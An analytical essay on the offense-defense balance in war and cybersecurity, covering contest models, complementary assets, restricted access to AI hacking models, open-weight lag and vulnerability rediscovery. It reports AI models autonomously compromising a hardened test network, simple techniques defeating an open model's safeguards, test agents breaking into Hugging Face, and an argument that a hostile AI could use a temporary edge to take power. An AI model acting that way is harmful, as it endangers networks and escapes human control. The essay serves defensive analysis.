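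The refinery's owner comes out well because a defense exists that works and costs 2% of what it protects. Without one, extra spending may not restore the old odds. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, use a version of the ratio form in which m measures the attacker's advantage:

attacker's chance of winning = mA / (mA + D)

At m = 1, equal forces have equal chances. At m = 1/3, the attacker needs three times the defender's forces for an even chance. If both sides value victory equally and neither has run out of resources, they spend equal amounts at any given m. When m rises from 1/3 to 1, both sides spend a third more, and the attacker's chance of winning rises from 25% to 50%. In this model, the extra spending doesn't offset any of the attacker's gain from the new technology.

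### Deaths are a poor measure of the balance

Cullen O'Keefe's *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* (2024) objects that the number of people who die in wars does not measure how easy it is to attack. A worldwide death rate adds up many pairs of opponents, each with its own balance. Even for one pair, a shift toward offense could raise or lower deaths, because theorists expect more wars when offense has the advantage but longer ones when defense does. The First World War, which favored defenders, is one of the highest peaks on the chart.

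O'Keefe proposes looking at territory instead. Russia, Canada, China and the United States control about 30% of the world's land, and he is 99% confident that the four strongest groups of 100,000 years ago controlled much less than 1%. This suggests that conquest has become easier over the very long run. But this measure also has confounders, because better administration and transport let states govern more land, and states acquired some of it by purchase or treaty.

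#### A model in which harm doesn't track the balance

Bressler and colleagues show how the costs of conflict can rise and then fall as attack gets easier. In their model, two identical states repeatedly choose how much of their resources to spend on arms and then whether to attack. War eliminates the loser, and the winner takes everything and never needs arms again. Peace lasts only if both states have enough arms that attacking isn't worth it.

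The table applies the model's equations to made-up values. Each state values each year half as much as the one before. The issues in dispute and the rival's territory are each worth half of a state's yearly resources, and a war takes a quarter of the winner's resources every year. Welfare is what a state can expect to consume and win, with later years discounted.

| Attacker's advantage (m) | Outcome | Share of resources spent on arms | Welfare of each state |
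|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Peace | 0.4% | 2.49 |
| 0.5 | Peace | 2% | 2.46 |
| 1 | Peace | 6% | 2.39 |
| 1.5 | Peace | 19% | 2.13 |
| 2 | War | 44% | 1.56 |
| 3 | War | 38% | 1.63 |
| 10 | War | 17% | 1.83 |

(At 1.5, both states might also attack out of fear of each other. The table follows the paper in assuming that they manage to avoid this.)

In the first four rows, nobody dies in war, even though the attacker's advantage grows fifteenfold. The change appears only in arms spending, which is about fifty times higher in the fourth row than in the first.

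Once war breaks out, further gains for the attacker raise average welfare, because arms spending falls and wars get shorter. Spending falls because striking first matters more than having the larger army. In a later version of the model, each military operation ends in stalemate with probability 1/(m + 1), so a war takes two operations on average at m = 1 and 1.1 at m = 10. Welfare is U-shaped, highest when defense is very strong, lowest in the middle, and somewhat higher again when offense is very strong. In the cases where war occurs, the average includes both the winner and the defeated state, which no longer exists.

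Napoleon's campaigns are one of the paper's examples. He invaded Austria in 1805 with 210,000 men and occupied Vienna in just over two months. In 1806 he invaded Prussia with 160,000 and reached Berlin in 19 days. Russia was harder to attack because it was larger and poorer, and an army could not live off the land there. He assembled 685,000 men for the invasion of 1812, and most of them died, deserted or were captured. Of the three campaigns, the one with the largest army was also the one in which attacking was hardest. Three campaigns can't prove the pattern, and the paper warns that leaders have often started wars they wrongly expected to be quick.

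Deterrence can completely break the link between harm and the balance. With the table's values, if a war took more than half of the winner's yearly resources every year, neither state would attack at any value of m. Bressler and colleagues suggest that nuclear weapons may have put much of the world in this position. A long peace between nuclear powers could therefore continue even as conventional attack became much easier.

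The model also leaves out other countries. *You Don't Understand the Offense Defense Balance* describes a fictional country that walls off its borders. The walls stop one neighbor's army, but they also make it safer for another to release a disease inside them, because the infection is less likely to spread back. A worldwide total would combine these two changes into one number.

### Peaks, rare disasters and delays

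Tabarrok's chart has a logarithmic scale, on which each step up multiplies the death rate by ten. According to Business Insider's *This insane chart shows how violence has spiked*, the rate was about 2 per 100,000 people in both 1400 and 2000, but about 150 in the Thirty Years' War of 1618–1648 and 200 in the Second World War. In a population of eight billion, an annual rate of 2 means 160,000 deaths, and 200 means 16 million. O'Keefe agrees that the scale hides these swings, but he thinks the lack of a long-run trend suggests an interesting kind of stability.

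Tabarrok says that no technology has pushed the death rate far outside its range between 1400 and 1650, a period that ends just after the Thirty Years' War. Ending the period in 1600 would change the conclusion, since O'Keefe reads the chart as showing no conflict above 100 deaths per 100,000 before 1600 and several per century afterward. O'Keefe takes this as a sign that the worst wars are getting more destructive.

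A reply to O'Keefe offers another explanation. Wars used to be local, so even a severe one hardly affected the world's death rate. The English Civil War killed about 4.5% of the population, by the commenter's figure, but few people elsewhere. Suppose ten equal regions each lose 5% of their people in one war per century. The world loses 0.5% of its people every decade if each war falls in a different decade, but 5% in a single decade if they all happen at once. The average over the century is the same in both cases, and so are the weapons. Higher peaks might therefore reflect larger alliances and empires rather than deadlier technology, but either way the worst decade has become much worse.

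Trends in rare events are hard to detect. *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2018) found that the likelihood of a large war between states has not changed detectably in 200 years. Only 95 wars between states took place from 1823 to 2003, and each killed between 1,000 and 16.6 million people in battle, according to *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019). The University of Colorado Boulder (2018) reported that Clauset's models imply the relative peace since 1945 would have to last another 100 to 140 years to count as a statistically significant trend. This is a problem for Tabarrok too, because if a real change could go undetected for more than a century, finding no trend is weak evidence that nothing changed. Clauset told Nautilus, in *Here's Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, that data on where and why wars happened might make a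 trend detectable sooner.

Some dangers don't appear in the record. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer who replied to Tabarrok, notes that countries could have built nuclear weapons designed to leave large areas uninhabitable, but had no practical use for them. Fewer than ten governments have had that choice, so their restraint is weak evidence of what a larger number of people would do with comparable power. The statistics are also subject to a selection effect, because nobody would be compiling them if an earlier shift had ended civilization.

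Even if the balance always returns to where it was, the delay can decide who survives. Siege cannon made medieval walls vulnerable in the early fifteenth century, and a new style of Italian fortress offset the advantage only decades later. That interval would barely be visible on a chart covering six centuries, but a city that fell during it got no benefit from the later design. In 1940 Germany defeated France before the French could adapt to its tank tactics. In 1941 the Soviet Union did even worse at first, with four million casualties in six months, but it had enough territory to retreat and learn. O'Keefe applies this to AI, arguing that a hostile AI system might need only one temporary advantage over humans if it used that advantage to take power permanently.

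Another reply to Tabarrok, from a commenter who posts as finm, explains how faster technology could make such delays matter more. Suppose an attack takes 50 days and the defenders need 5 days to decide how to respond. If machines make both sides' work ten times faster but people still need 5 days to decide, the attack is over by the time the defenders act. Finm was not sure that this would happen in practice.

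### Separating a stable balance from one that was costly to offset

The historical record is better evidence about harm than about the offense-defense balance. Over the six centuries it covers, it counts against the idea that better weapons automatically lead to more and more deaths. But as Ben Stewart argues in a reply to Tabarrok, it doesn't settle whether technologies shift the balance, since castles, cannon, machine guns and tanks all seem to have done so in their time.

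A steady number of break-ins doesn't show that defenders are as well off as before. Suppose hackers attack 100 companies a year and succeed 10% of the time, causing ten break-ins. Then better tools double their success rate. The companies might double their security spending and bring the rate back to 10%. Or half of them might take their valuable systems offline, leaving 50 targets and a 20% success rate. Either way, there are still ten break-ins a year, but the companies are worse off because they spend more on security or have lost online access to valuable systems.

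Comments on the LessWrong copy suggest looking at data such as security spending as a share of all IT spending. If harm and that share both stay level, the balance has probably been stable. If harm stays level while the share rises, defenders are paying to offset a shift toward offense.

Another factor is how much people are willing to expose to attack. During the Second World War, governments assembled teams of brilliant people to read each other's coded messages, and it was unclear whether the codemakers or the codebreakers would win. Today anyone can download free encryption software that even a major government probably can't break directly. This greatly favored defense, but cybercrime persisted because people responded by moving much more of the economy online. Break-ins per dollar of online business would therefore reflect the improvement in defense better than total break-ins.

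It would also help to know how the cost of the same attack, such as breaking into a typical hospital with up-to-date software, changes from year to year. For wars, the closest equivalent is how often an attacker wins quickly against an opponent of about equal strength. Bressler and colleagues cite an unpublished 1995 paper in which James Fearon proposed judging the balance by how wars between equals unfold, with long wars of attrition suggesting that defense has the advantage and short, decisive ones suggesting that offense does. Researchers would still have to allow for selection, since those who expect to lose usually don't attack.

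## The view that scarce complementary assets decide who gains from cheap AI

A hospital and a gang trying to extort it can rent the same AI model at the same price. But the hospital can also change its own network and read its login records, while the gang needs a way in and a way to avoid the police. Economists call these complementary assets, the things someone needs besides a technology to get results from it. If they stay scarce while AI gets cheap, the offense-defense balance will depend less on how much AI work each side can afford than on which of these assets each side has.

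### From business strategy to Stuxnet

The idea became well known through a 1986 article by the economist David Teece on why inventors often fail to profit from their inventions. The British company EMI invented the CT scanner, which combines X-ray images into a picture of the inside of the body, and began selling it in the United States in 1973. Hospitals needed training and servicing for such a complicated machine, and EMI was less able to provide them than General Electric, which already sold X-ray equipment. EMI lost its lead and left the business within about eight years. Teece concluded that when competitors can easily copy an invention, most of the profit tends to go to whoever owns the complementary assets.

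He also distinguished generic assets, which a company can buy when it needs them, from specialized ones, which someone has to build around a particular product. For a hacker, computing power is generic, while knowledge of how one hospital's network fits together is specialized and takes time to gather.

Rebecca Slayton reached a similar view of hacking in a 2017 article. She argued that the costs of attack and defense depend mainly on the organizational skill needed to manage complicated technology, so analysts can assess the balance only for particular opponents with particular goals. In her view, attackers succeed so often because many defenders manage their systems badly and attackers usually have simpler goals. Damaging machinery precisely is much harder. She estimated that the Stuxnet attack on Natanz very likely cost the attackers much more than defending against it cost Iran. She also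 estimated that each side valued success at roughly a hundred times what it spent, which suggests that neither had much reason to care about the difference in cost.

Jon Lindsay had studied the same attack in a 2013 article. Natanz had no direct internet connection, so the attackers needed a way to carry the code inside. They also needed detailed knowledge of the plant's controllers and centrifuges, and a way to test the code before using it. Lindsay concluded that hacking gave strong states a little more power over weak ones, contrary to the common belief that it helps the weak against the strong.

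In 2022, Lindsay and the economist Avi Goldfarb extended the argument to AI in war. They argued that as machine learning makes predictions cheaper, good data and judgment about how to use the predictions become more valuable. Both are often scarce in war, and each side will try to damage the other's. For instance, if an army relies on software to recognize tanks, its enemy has a reason to build convincing decoys. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expected military AI to bring friction and uncertainty rather than quick, decisive victories.

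These studies explain well why hacking tools alone did not make weak states strong. But Slayton and Lindsay drew heavily on a single attack, which human experts prepared with the backing of two governments. Expert skill was one of the scarce assets, and AI may now be able to replace some of it. The argument therefore needs a way to distinguish assets AI can replace from those it can't.

### How well AI can replace other assets

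Economists express this with a production function, which gives the output from a combination of inputs. Let X be the AI work a side can do and K the amount it has of some other asset. One common form is:

Y = (½X^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is the side's output, meaning how much effective attack or defense it produces. ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. At ρ = 1, they are perfect substitutes, and output is their average. As ρ approaches 0, the formula becomes the square root of X × K, a case of the Cobb-Douglas function. When ρ is negative, the inputs are poor substitutes. At ρ = −1, output is 2XK / (X + K), which can never exceed 2K, however large X becomes.

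The table is an illustration, not a result from the literature. The defender has K = 4, the attacker has K = 1, and both do the same amount of AI work. Each entry is the defender's output divided by the attacker's.

| AI work by each side | Poor substitutes (ρ = −1) | Cobb-Douglas | Perfect substitutes (ρ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.07 | 2 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 2 | 1.3 |
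| 100 | 3.9 | 2 | 1.03 |
| 1,000 | 3.99 | 2 | 1.003 |

If AI substitutes poorly for K, the defender's lead grows until it equals the full fourfold difference in K, because K hardly matters while both sides are short of AI work but becomes the only limit once AI work is abundant. If AI is a perfect substitute, the defender's lead fades as AI work comes to outweigh everything else. In the Cobb-Douglas case, equal growth in AI work leaves the ratio at 2.

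The first column also shows why cheap AI can make other assets more valuable. Doubling the attacker's K raises the attacker's output by 5% when each side does 0.1 units of AI work, and by 98% when each side does 100 units.

A contest success function converts the two sides' outputs into the attacker's chance of success. Under the ratio form, that chance falls from 48% to 20% down the first column, stays at 33% in the Cobb-Douglas column, and rises from 21% to 50% in the last. Under the difference form, the chance can change even when the ratio of outputs doesn't. In the Cobb-Douglas case, the attacker's output is 1 and the defender's is 2 when each side does one unit of AI work. When each does 100 units, the outputs are 10 and 20, and the attacker's chance falls from 27% to almost nothing.

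The formula doesn't require the defender to hold more K. If a foreign intelligence agency attacks a small law firm, the agency probably has at least four times the firm's assets, so the first column describes the attacker's growing lead. The argument therefore implies an advantage for defense only where defenders are better equipped.

### A defender who can fix only six flaws

A shortage of K can also remove the later phase in which Garfinkel and Dafoe expect the defender to gain. In their model of the search for software vulnerabilities, suppose the program has ten vulnerabilities but the defender can fix only six. The other four might be in old equipment whose manufacturer has gone out of business, so no one will write the fixes. This example isn't in their paper.

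| Effort by each side | Expected zero-days, no limit on fixes | At most 8 fixes | At most 6 fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 10 or more | 0 | 2 | 4 |

(The term "zero-day" is slightly loose here, because the defender may know about a flaw that it can't fix.)

If the defender can fix at most six flaws, the figure dips from 2.5 to 2.4 and then climbs to 4. Apart from that dip, there is no defensive phase, because more AI work helps the attacker find the remaining four flaws but doesn't help a defender who is already fixing as many as it can.

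With a limit of eight fixes, the figure ends at 2, below the peak of 2.5, so the defender still gains something from high investment. In this example, the defender ends up better off than at the peak only if it can fix more than three-quarters of the flaws.

A defender who can fix only six of the ten flaws can do better by choosing which ones to fix. If both sides find the same easy flaws first and the defender fixes those six, an attacker with an effort of 6 has no flaws left to exploit. But an attacker who finds all ten still has four left, whichever six the defender fixed. The defender would then have to limit the damage in other ways, such as disconnecting the old equipment.

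Attackers can face limits too. Suppose a gang has enough skilled people to work on only two flaws, however many its AI tools could find. The expected number of flaws it can use is then 1.6 when the defender's effort is 2, 1 when it is 5, and zero when it is 10. The curve peaks early and low, and most of the growth in investment helps the defender. Who benefits from cheap AI therefore depends partly on which side runs out of other assets first.

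### What each side already has

| Asset | Who usually has it | How far AI can replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to change a system | Its owner | Hardly at all, though a successful intruder can seize control |
| Source code and design documents | The software's maker, or everyone if it is open source | Partly, since AI can analyze programs without the source code |
| Logs of normal activity | The system's owner | Hardly at all |
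| Large amounts of computing | Rich states and technology companies | Hardly at all, but one attack needs little |
| Skilled security staff | Governments and large companies | Partly, and increasingly |
| Early access to restricted AI models | Organizations that the developer selects | Fully, once comparable models are public |
| A way into the target | An attacker has to obtain it | Partly |
| Knowledge of the target | The owner has it, and an attacker has to gather it | Partly |
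| Operators to run an attack | Criminal groups and intelligence agencies | Partly, and increasingly |

Most of these assets favor the defender, at least in principle. A company decides what software it runs and can watch everything that happens on its network, while an intruder has to accomplish something there without standing out. For this reason, *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, which is otherwise pessimistic about defense, predicts that defenders who pay for thorough monitoring will eventually have a decisive advantage in detecting intruders.

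Skill seems to be the asset that AI is replacing fastest. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong protections and no deliberately planted attack route. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the research part of the network in every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The successful models were given no passwords and no instructions beyond the goal. They ran experiments on the network and built their own tools, the kind of work that Slayton and Lindsay thought was scarce. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168.

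At that price, a lack of computing won't stop anyone from attacking one network. Computing would matter more to an attacker trying to break into a million networks, which would cost $168 million at the same rate.

The test left out several of the defender's assets, though. Nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms, and AISI had turned off a standard Windows protection for technical reasons. A mistake in the setup also gave the models an easier start than intended. An official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against reading the result as proof that AI could evade a capable security team. The test is strong evidence that AI can replace an expert's technical skill, but it provides little evidence on whether that skill is enough against a defender that uses its other assets.

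Attackers may also need fewer operators. When Anthropic tested an AI model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, building an attack from two publicly known flaws, one of them in the Chrome browser, took 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of AI work, and cost $20.40 (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). Criminals may need less protection from the law, too. Investigators often identify hackers by their reused tools and working hours, but *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* points out that AI can write new tools for each attack and work around the clock.

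An attacker needs more than a working exploit. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of a Firefox exploit that lets a website steal files from a visitor's computer. Someone still has to set up the website and get people to visit it. A few weeks earlier, Lambert had argued that public access to a model as strong as Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's restricted model, would have been more or less fine. A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October 2026 made him nervous about that claim, though he largely stood by it. The lack of disaster up to then fits the view that attackers are short of other assets, but it also fits a delay between getting a tool and using it.

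### Why a bigger budget keeps its lead

How good an AI model a developer can train depends on how much it can spend on computing. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) asked what happens to rich developers' lead as training gets cheaper. The cost of training a model to classify images with 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

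As training gets cheaper, more people can afford a model of any given quality, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. Everyone can also train a better model with the same money, which they call the performance effect. The access effect lets poorer developers eventually match today's best models, but by then the performance effect has given the richest developers better ones.

We can illustrate the argument, which doesn't depend on a specific formula, by supposing that each tenfold increase in budget or efficiency adds one point of performance, up to a ceiling of 10.

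| Efficiency compared with today | $1 billion budget | $10 million budget | $10,000 budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| 10 | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The ceiling lets the other developers eventually catch up with the richest, which would otherwise always be two points ahead of the second and five ahead of the third. Pilz and colleagues give the example of software that reads handwritten digits, which has been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget no longer improves it much.

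Their simplest model assumes that budgets stay constant, but leading developers have increased theirs quickly. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million in 2020, and training GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million by 2023. Leaders also keep more of their discoveries secret, which widens their lead over other developers. But that lead can disappear very quickly if a leader publishes its model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, or if someone steals them.

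Pilz and colleagues suggest using the lead for defense. For example, the strongest models could find vulnerabilities before weaker models can exploit them. Even near the performance ceiling, a rich defender could run more copies of its model. They don't expect this to work everywhere. A model that is excellent at predicting protein shapes may not easily find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a slightly worse model.

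The argument is convincing about who will have the best models, but less so about how much that helps defenders. Developers and defenders are mostly different organizations, so the lead protects a hospital only if a developer lets the hospital, or its suppliers, use the better model. The lead can also stay the same size but give defenders less time. Ignoring the ceiling, the $10 million developer in the example reaches the richest developer's current level once efficiency has grown a hundredfold. That takes two years if efficiency grows tenfold each year, and one year if it grows a hundredfold each year. The gap is two points in both cases, but defenders have half as long to prepare in the second.

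### Who gets the strongest models first

Anthropic has tried to give defenders such a lead. When it announced Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026, it did not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public, but named eleven outside partners that would use the model for defense: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Over 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use. Some partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

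*Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries in June, including some in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing them makes sense if the aim is to protect as many people as possible with a few licenses. But only about 200 organizations had access to the most advanced tools, and Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need it.

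In October, Anthropic replaced this arrangement with three levels of access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the requirements:

- Defense Access is for investigating attacks and checking vulnerabilities. Organizations and individuals can apply, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days.
- Red Team Access is for testing systems by attacking them with permission. Only organizations can apply, with up to 75 users each. An in-house team must show proof of a security program, such as a recognized certificate, and evidence of its testers' skill.
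- Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids and bank transfer networks, with up to 25 users. Anthropic reviews every application together with the US government.

Anyone can still use Anthropic's ordinary models to review code or patch known problems. But the higher levels of access require complementary assets. An organization needs a competent security team before it can use the strongest tools to test its own defenses. One without such a team can hire an approved security firm, which needs separate permission to serve customers. The caution is understandable, because a weak applicant could let the access fall into the wrong hands, but it also means the best-equipped defenders benefit first.

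Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes a fund of $35 million in credits for organizations that help open-source maintainers secure their projects.

### How long restricted access lasts

Restricting a model helps only until attackers can get a similar one elsewhere. The most likely source is an open-weight model, which anyone can download, modify and run on their own machines. The developer can't monitor its use or withdraw it, and users can remove its safeguards.

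In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best open-weight models performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. AISI estimated that the gap was 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The 4-month figure came from 70 short tasks, on which Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2, released in June, matched the best closed models of February. The 7-month figure came from simulated attacks on whole networks. One of these had 32 steps, and AISI estimated that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in it as a closed model from the previous November. AISI considers the network tests weaker evidence because there were fewer of them.

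The open models were also cheaper, with a long attempt at that network attack costing about $85 with the closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. AISI noted that it had made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so the true gap might be slightly smaller. It also warned that the figures couldn't be used to predict how soon an open model would match Mythos Preview, which was a much larger jump. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

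Zhipu AI released the stronger GLM-5.3 in August, about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Kumari reports that on a test of attacking Chrome, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. They work at Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu AI and has an interest in the case for restricting models. But an independent estimate by Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, also found a short lag. On the hacking index of the research organization Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 scored as high as the best closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier.

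In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. One company had such a model in under three months, but the forecast was about many companies.

Open models also give defenders tools they can use without asking permission. When AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The model helped because Hugging Face had people who could quickly put it to use.

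### Organizations that adopt late

Many organizations don't have such people. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* calls them "trailing-edge organizations" and argues that models of how the balance scales don't describe them well. Those models assume that a defender recognizes the risk and can increase its investment soon enough to make a difference. A British government survey found that only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

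The 2017 attack on Equifax, an American company that keeps records of people's debts, shows that defenders sometimes lack something other than money. On March 6, the maintainers of Apache Struts, a free tool for building web applications, announced a serious flaw. The US government alerted Equifax, whose staff began patching at once and within days thought they had finished. But they had missed one old application, and attackers got in through it on May 13. Equifax did not notice until July 30. The attackers took the records of about 148 million Americans.

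Equifax had a security executive and an IT department. Years earlier, an audit had recommended automatic patching and a complete inventory of its systems, but the company had not acted on it. Responsibility was split between two executives whose teams communicated poorly. As a result, Equifax did not know that the server needed patching, even though it had full legal authority over it. In the production function, its useful K was much smaller than an outsider would have guessed.

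AI could have helped by finding the forgotten server. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* agrees, but argues that such tools will reach late adopters slowly. Tools that review code can work almost anywhere because companies use the same few programming languages, but tools that keep inventories or monitor networks have to fit each company's own mix of old and new systems, which takes staff and money. Writing fixes faster wouldn't help much, since many attacks succeed long after a fix exists.

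Late adopters may not be able to catch up by spending more after an attack. If many are attacked at once, they will compete for the same small pool of experts. Even a well-run organization may depend on a slow supplier. In 2014, when researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, websites could update quickly, but owners of devices such as industrial controllers had to wait weeks for the manufacturer to release a new version. Some never got one because the manufacturer had closed.

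This argument rests mostly on plausible incentives and a few well-known cases. Equifax is an extreme example, and the survey describes businesses' policies rather than how quickly they patch. The argument still exposes a weakness in the idea that owning a system gives defenders an advantage, because authority over a system helps an organization only if it can use that authority.

### Whether the lead outlasts the fixes

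Suppose defenders get a stronger model some months before attackers do, and need one month to find the flaws, one to write the fixes and three to install them. A seven-month lead would leave two months to spare, but a four-month lead would leave users exposed for a month. If AI cut the first two steps to a few days, the four-month lead would be enough, with about three weeks left for delays in installing the fixes. An organization as slow as Equifax, which went almost five months without patching one server, would still be late.

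Defenders' lead doesn't have to be permanent. Each new generation of models may find flaws that the last one missed, and attackers will get comparable models some months later. Defenders stay ahead if they finish each round of fixes before then. Faster AI progress makes this harder if it shortens the lag. Published fixes can shorten the lag further. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could reconstruct some Firefox flaws from the repairs before users received them.

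A software company in Project Glasswing has a reasonable chance of keeping up, at least on code it controls and can update automatically. A hospital outside the program benefits when that company sends it a fix. But the hospital may have no head start on its own custom software. If nobody with early access examines that code, the hospital and a criminal gang can both start on the day an open-weight model comes out. A critic of open release told The Next Web that a ransomware crew changes its tactics in a week, which a hospital can't do.

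## Does the supply of vulnerabilities run out?

Defenders wouldn't need a permanent lead over attackers if they could find and fix every vulnerability. They can in Garfinkel and Dafoe's software model, because the supply of vulnerabilities is fixed. Security researchers have disagreed for more than twenty years about whether this is true of real programs, and AI models that search code cheaply have renewed the debate.

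### Do defenders find the flaws that attackers use?

Announcing a fix can do harm. Attackers learn about the flaw from the announcement and can break into machines whose owners haven't installed the fix yet. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, worked out when the announcement is worth it. Let C_pub be the damage that follows an announcement, C_priv the extra damage if attackers find the flaw first and use it in secret, and p the chance that they would ever find it themselves. Announcing the flaw reduces the expected damage only if:

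p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If attackers' secret use of a flaw would add a fifth to the damage, finding the flaw does more good than harm only if p, the chance that attackers would find it too, is above 83%. If there are so many flaws that attackers would almost never find the same one, p is close to zero, and finding flaws does more harm than good unless the software's maker can fix them without revealing them.

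To estimate p, Rescorla took a US government database of vulnerabilities and dated each flaw by the release of the earliest version that contained it. If fixing flaws used up the supply, people should find fewer in a given version as it ages. He found no statistically significant decline in any of the four operating systems he examined separately, which included Windows NT 4.0 with 111 flaws and Solaris 2.5.1 with 106. When he grouped flaws by the year they entered the software, from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. Pooling all the flaws did produce a downward curve, which implies about a 22% chance that someone would find a given flaw within a year. Rescorla considered this an overestimate because a study of only a few years misses many of the flaws that take longest to find.

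The main weakness of this evidence is that it includes no measure of search effort. A steady number of discoveries could mean that the supply is barely shrinking, or that it is shrinking while more and more people search.

In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005), Ozment found signs that the supply of vulnerabilities was being depleted in OpenBSD, an operating system known for careful attention to security. His later work with Stuart Schechter used more data and found that the depletion began later and went more slowly than he had first estimated. Ozment's dissertation also reports strong anecdotal evidence that people working independently find the same flaws. A programmer had made the same point to Rescorla in a 2004 mailing-list exchange, saying that in his experience, others were likely to find the same bugs he did. Rescorla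 answered that nobody had studied the question enough.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) examined a private collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. Outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the vulnerabilities in a given stockpile within a year and, according to CyberScoop, only 0.87% within 90 days. On average, an exploit stayed secret for 6.9 years after its discovery.

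These figures don't fit a constant rate of discovery. At a constant rate, an average life of 6.9 years would mean that about 13% of the vulnerabilities became public each year and nearly 90% within 14 years. CyberScoop gives 40% for the 14 years, perhaps because many exploits in the collection were only a few years old. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that the data set is small and possibly unusual, and that it records when flaws became public, not how often a rival government found them and kept them secret.

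In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) studied more than 2,600 vulnerabilities and found that 12.7% were discovered independently more than once. The rate was 10.8% for the Chrome browser and 21.9% for Android phones. In both, more than 60% of the repeat discoveries came within a month of the original disclosure.

If searches are independent, any of these rates would leave defenders far from saturation. But the flaws in a professional's private collection are probably harder to find than average, which may be why the RAND rate is lower. Rescorla suggested that some flaws are obvious enough for many people to find, while a large number of others are rarely found, which would fit both studies. All of this evidence dates from before AI models could search code, so it shows only how far human searchers and older tools had got.

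### The cost of the next flaw

A fuzzer is a program that feeds another program many random or altered inputs and records which ones make it crash. Because fuzzers run without human help, they show what happens when a searcher only buys more computing. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, ran two popular fuzzers on almost three hundred open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. They treated a run twice as long as equivalent to twice as many machines, rather than running hundreds of machines at once. This ignores the overhead of coordinating machines, so it makes large-scale fuzzing look better than it is.

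They found that adding machines speeds up the rediscovery of known flaws far more than it produces new ones. By this method, 512 machines would trigger the same crashes in under a minute that took one machine nearly six hours. But each time they wanted to find a few more flaws in the same time, they had to double the number of machines. For some programs, the gains were even smaller. In the network tool Wireshark, 64 machines reached no more of the code in 45 minutes than eight did.

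One exception was the library libxml2, where the fuzzer began to reach new code faster after a long, slow phase. A long period with few discoveries therefore doesn't prove that a search has finished.

Böhme and Falk give a hypothetical example in which Google's fuzzers, running on 25,000 machines, have stopped finding bugs. Google then runs them on 2.5 million machines for a month and finds and fixes five new critical bugs. They estimate that an attacker who then ran the same fuzzers on 250 million machines would find at most five more.

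The model behind their paper also gives a general formula for what the attacker finds. Let S(n) be the expected number of flaws found with n random inputs. If the defender tries D inputs and the attacker independently tries A, the expected number of flaws that the attacker finds and the defender misses is:

S(A + D) − S(D)

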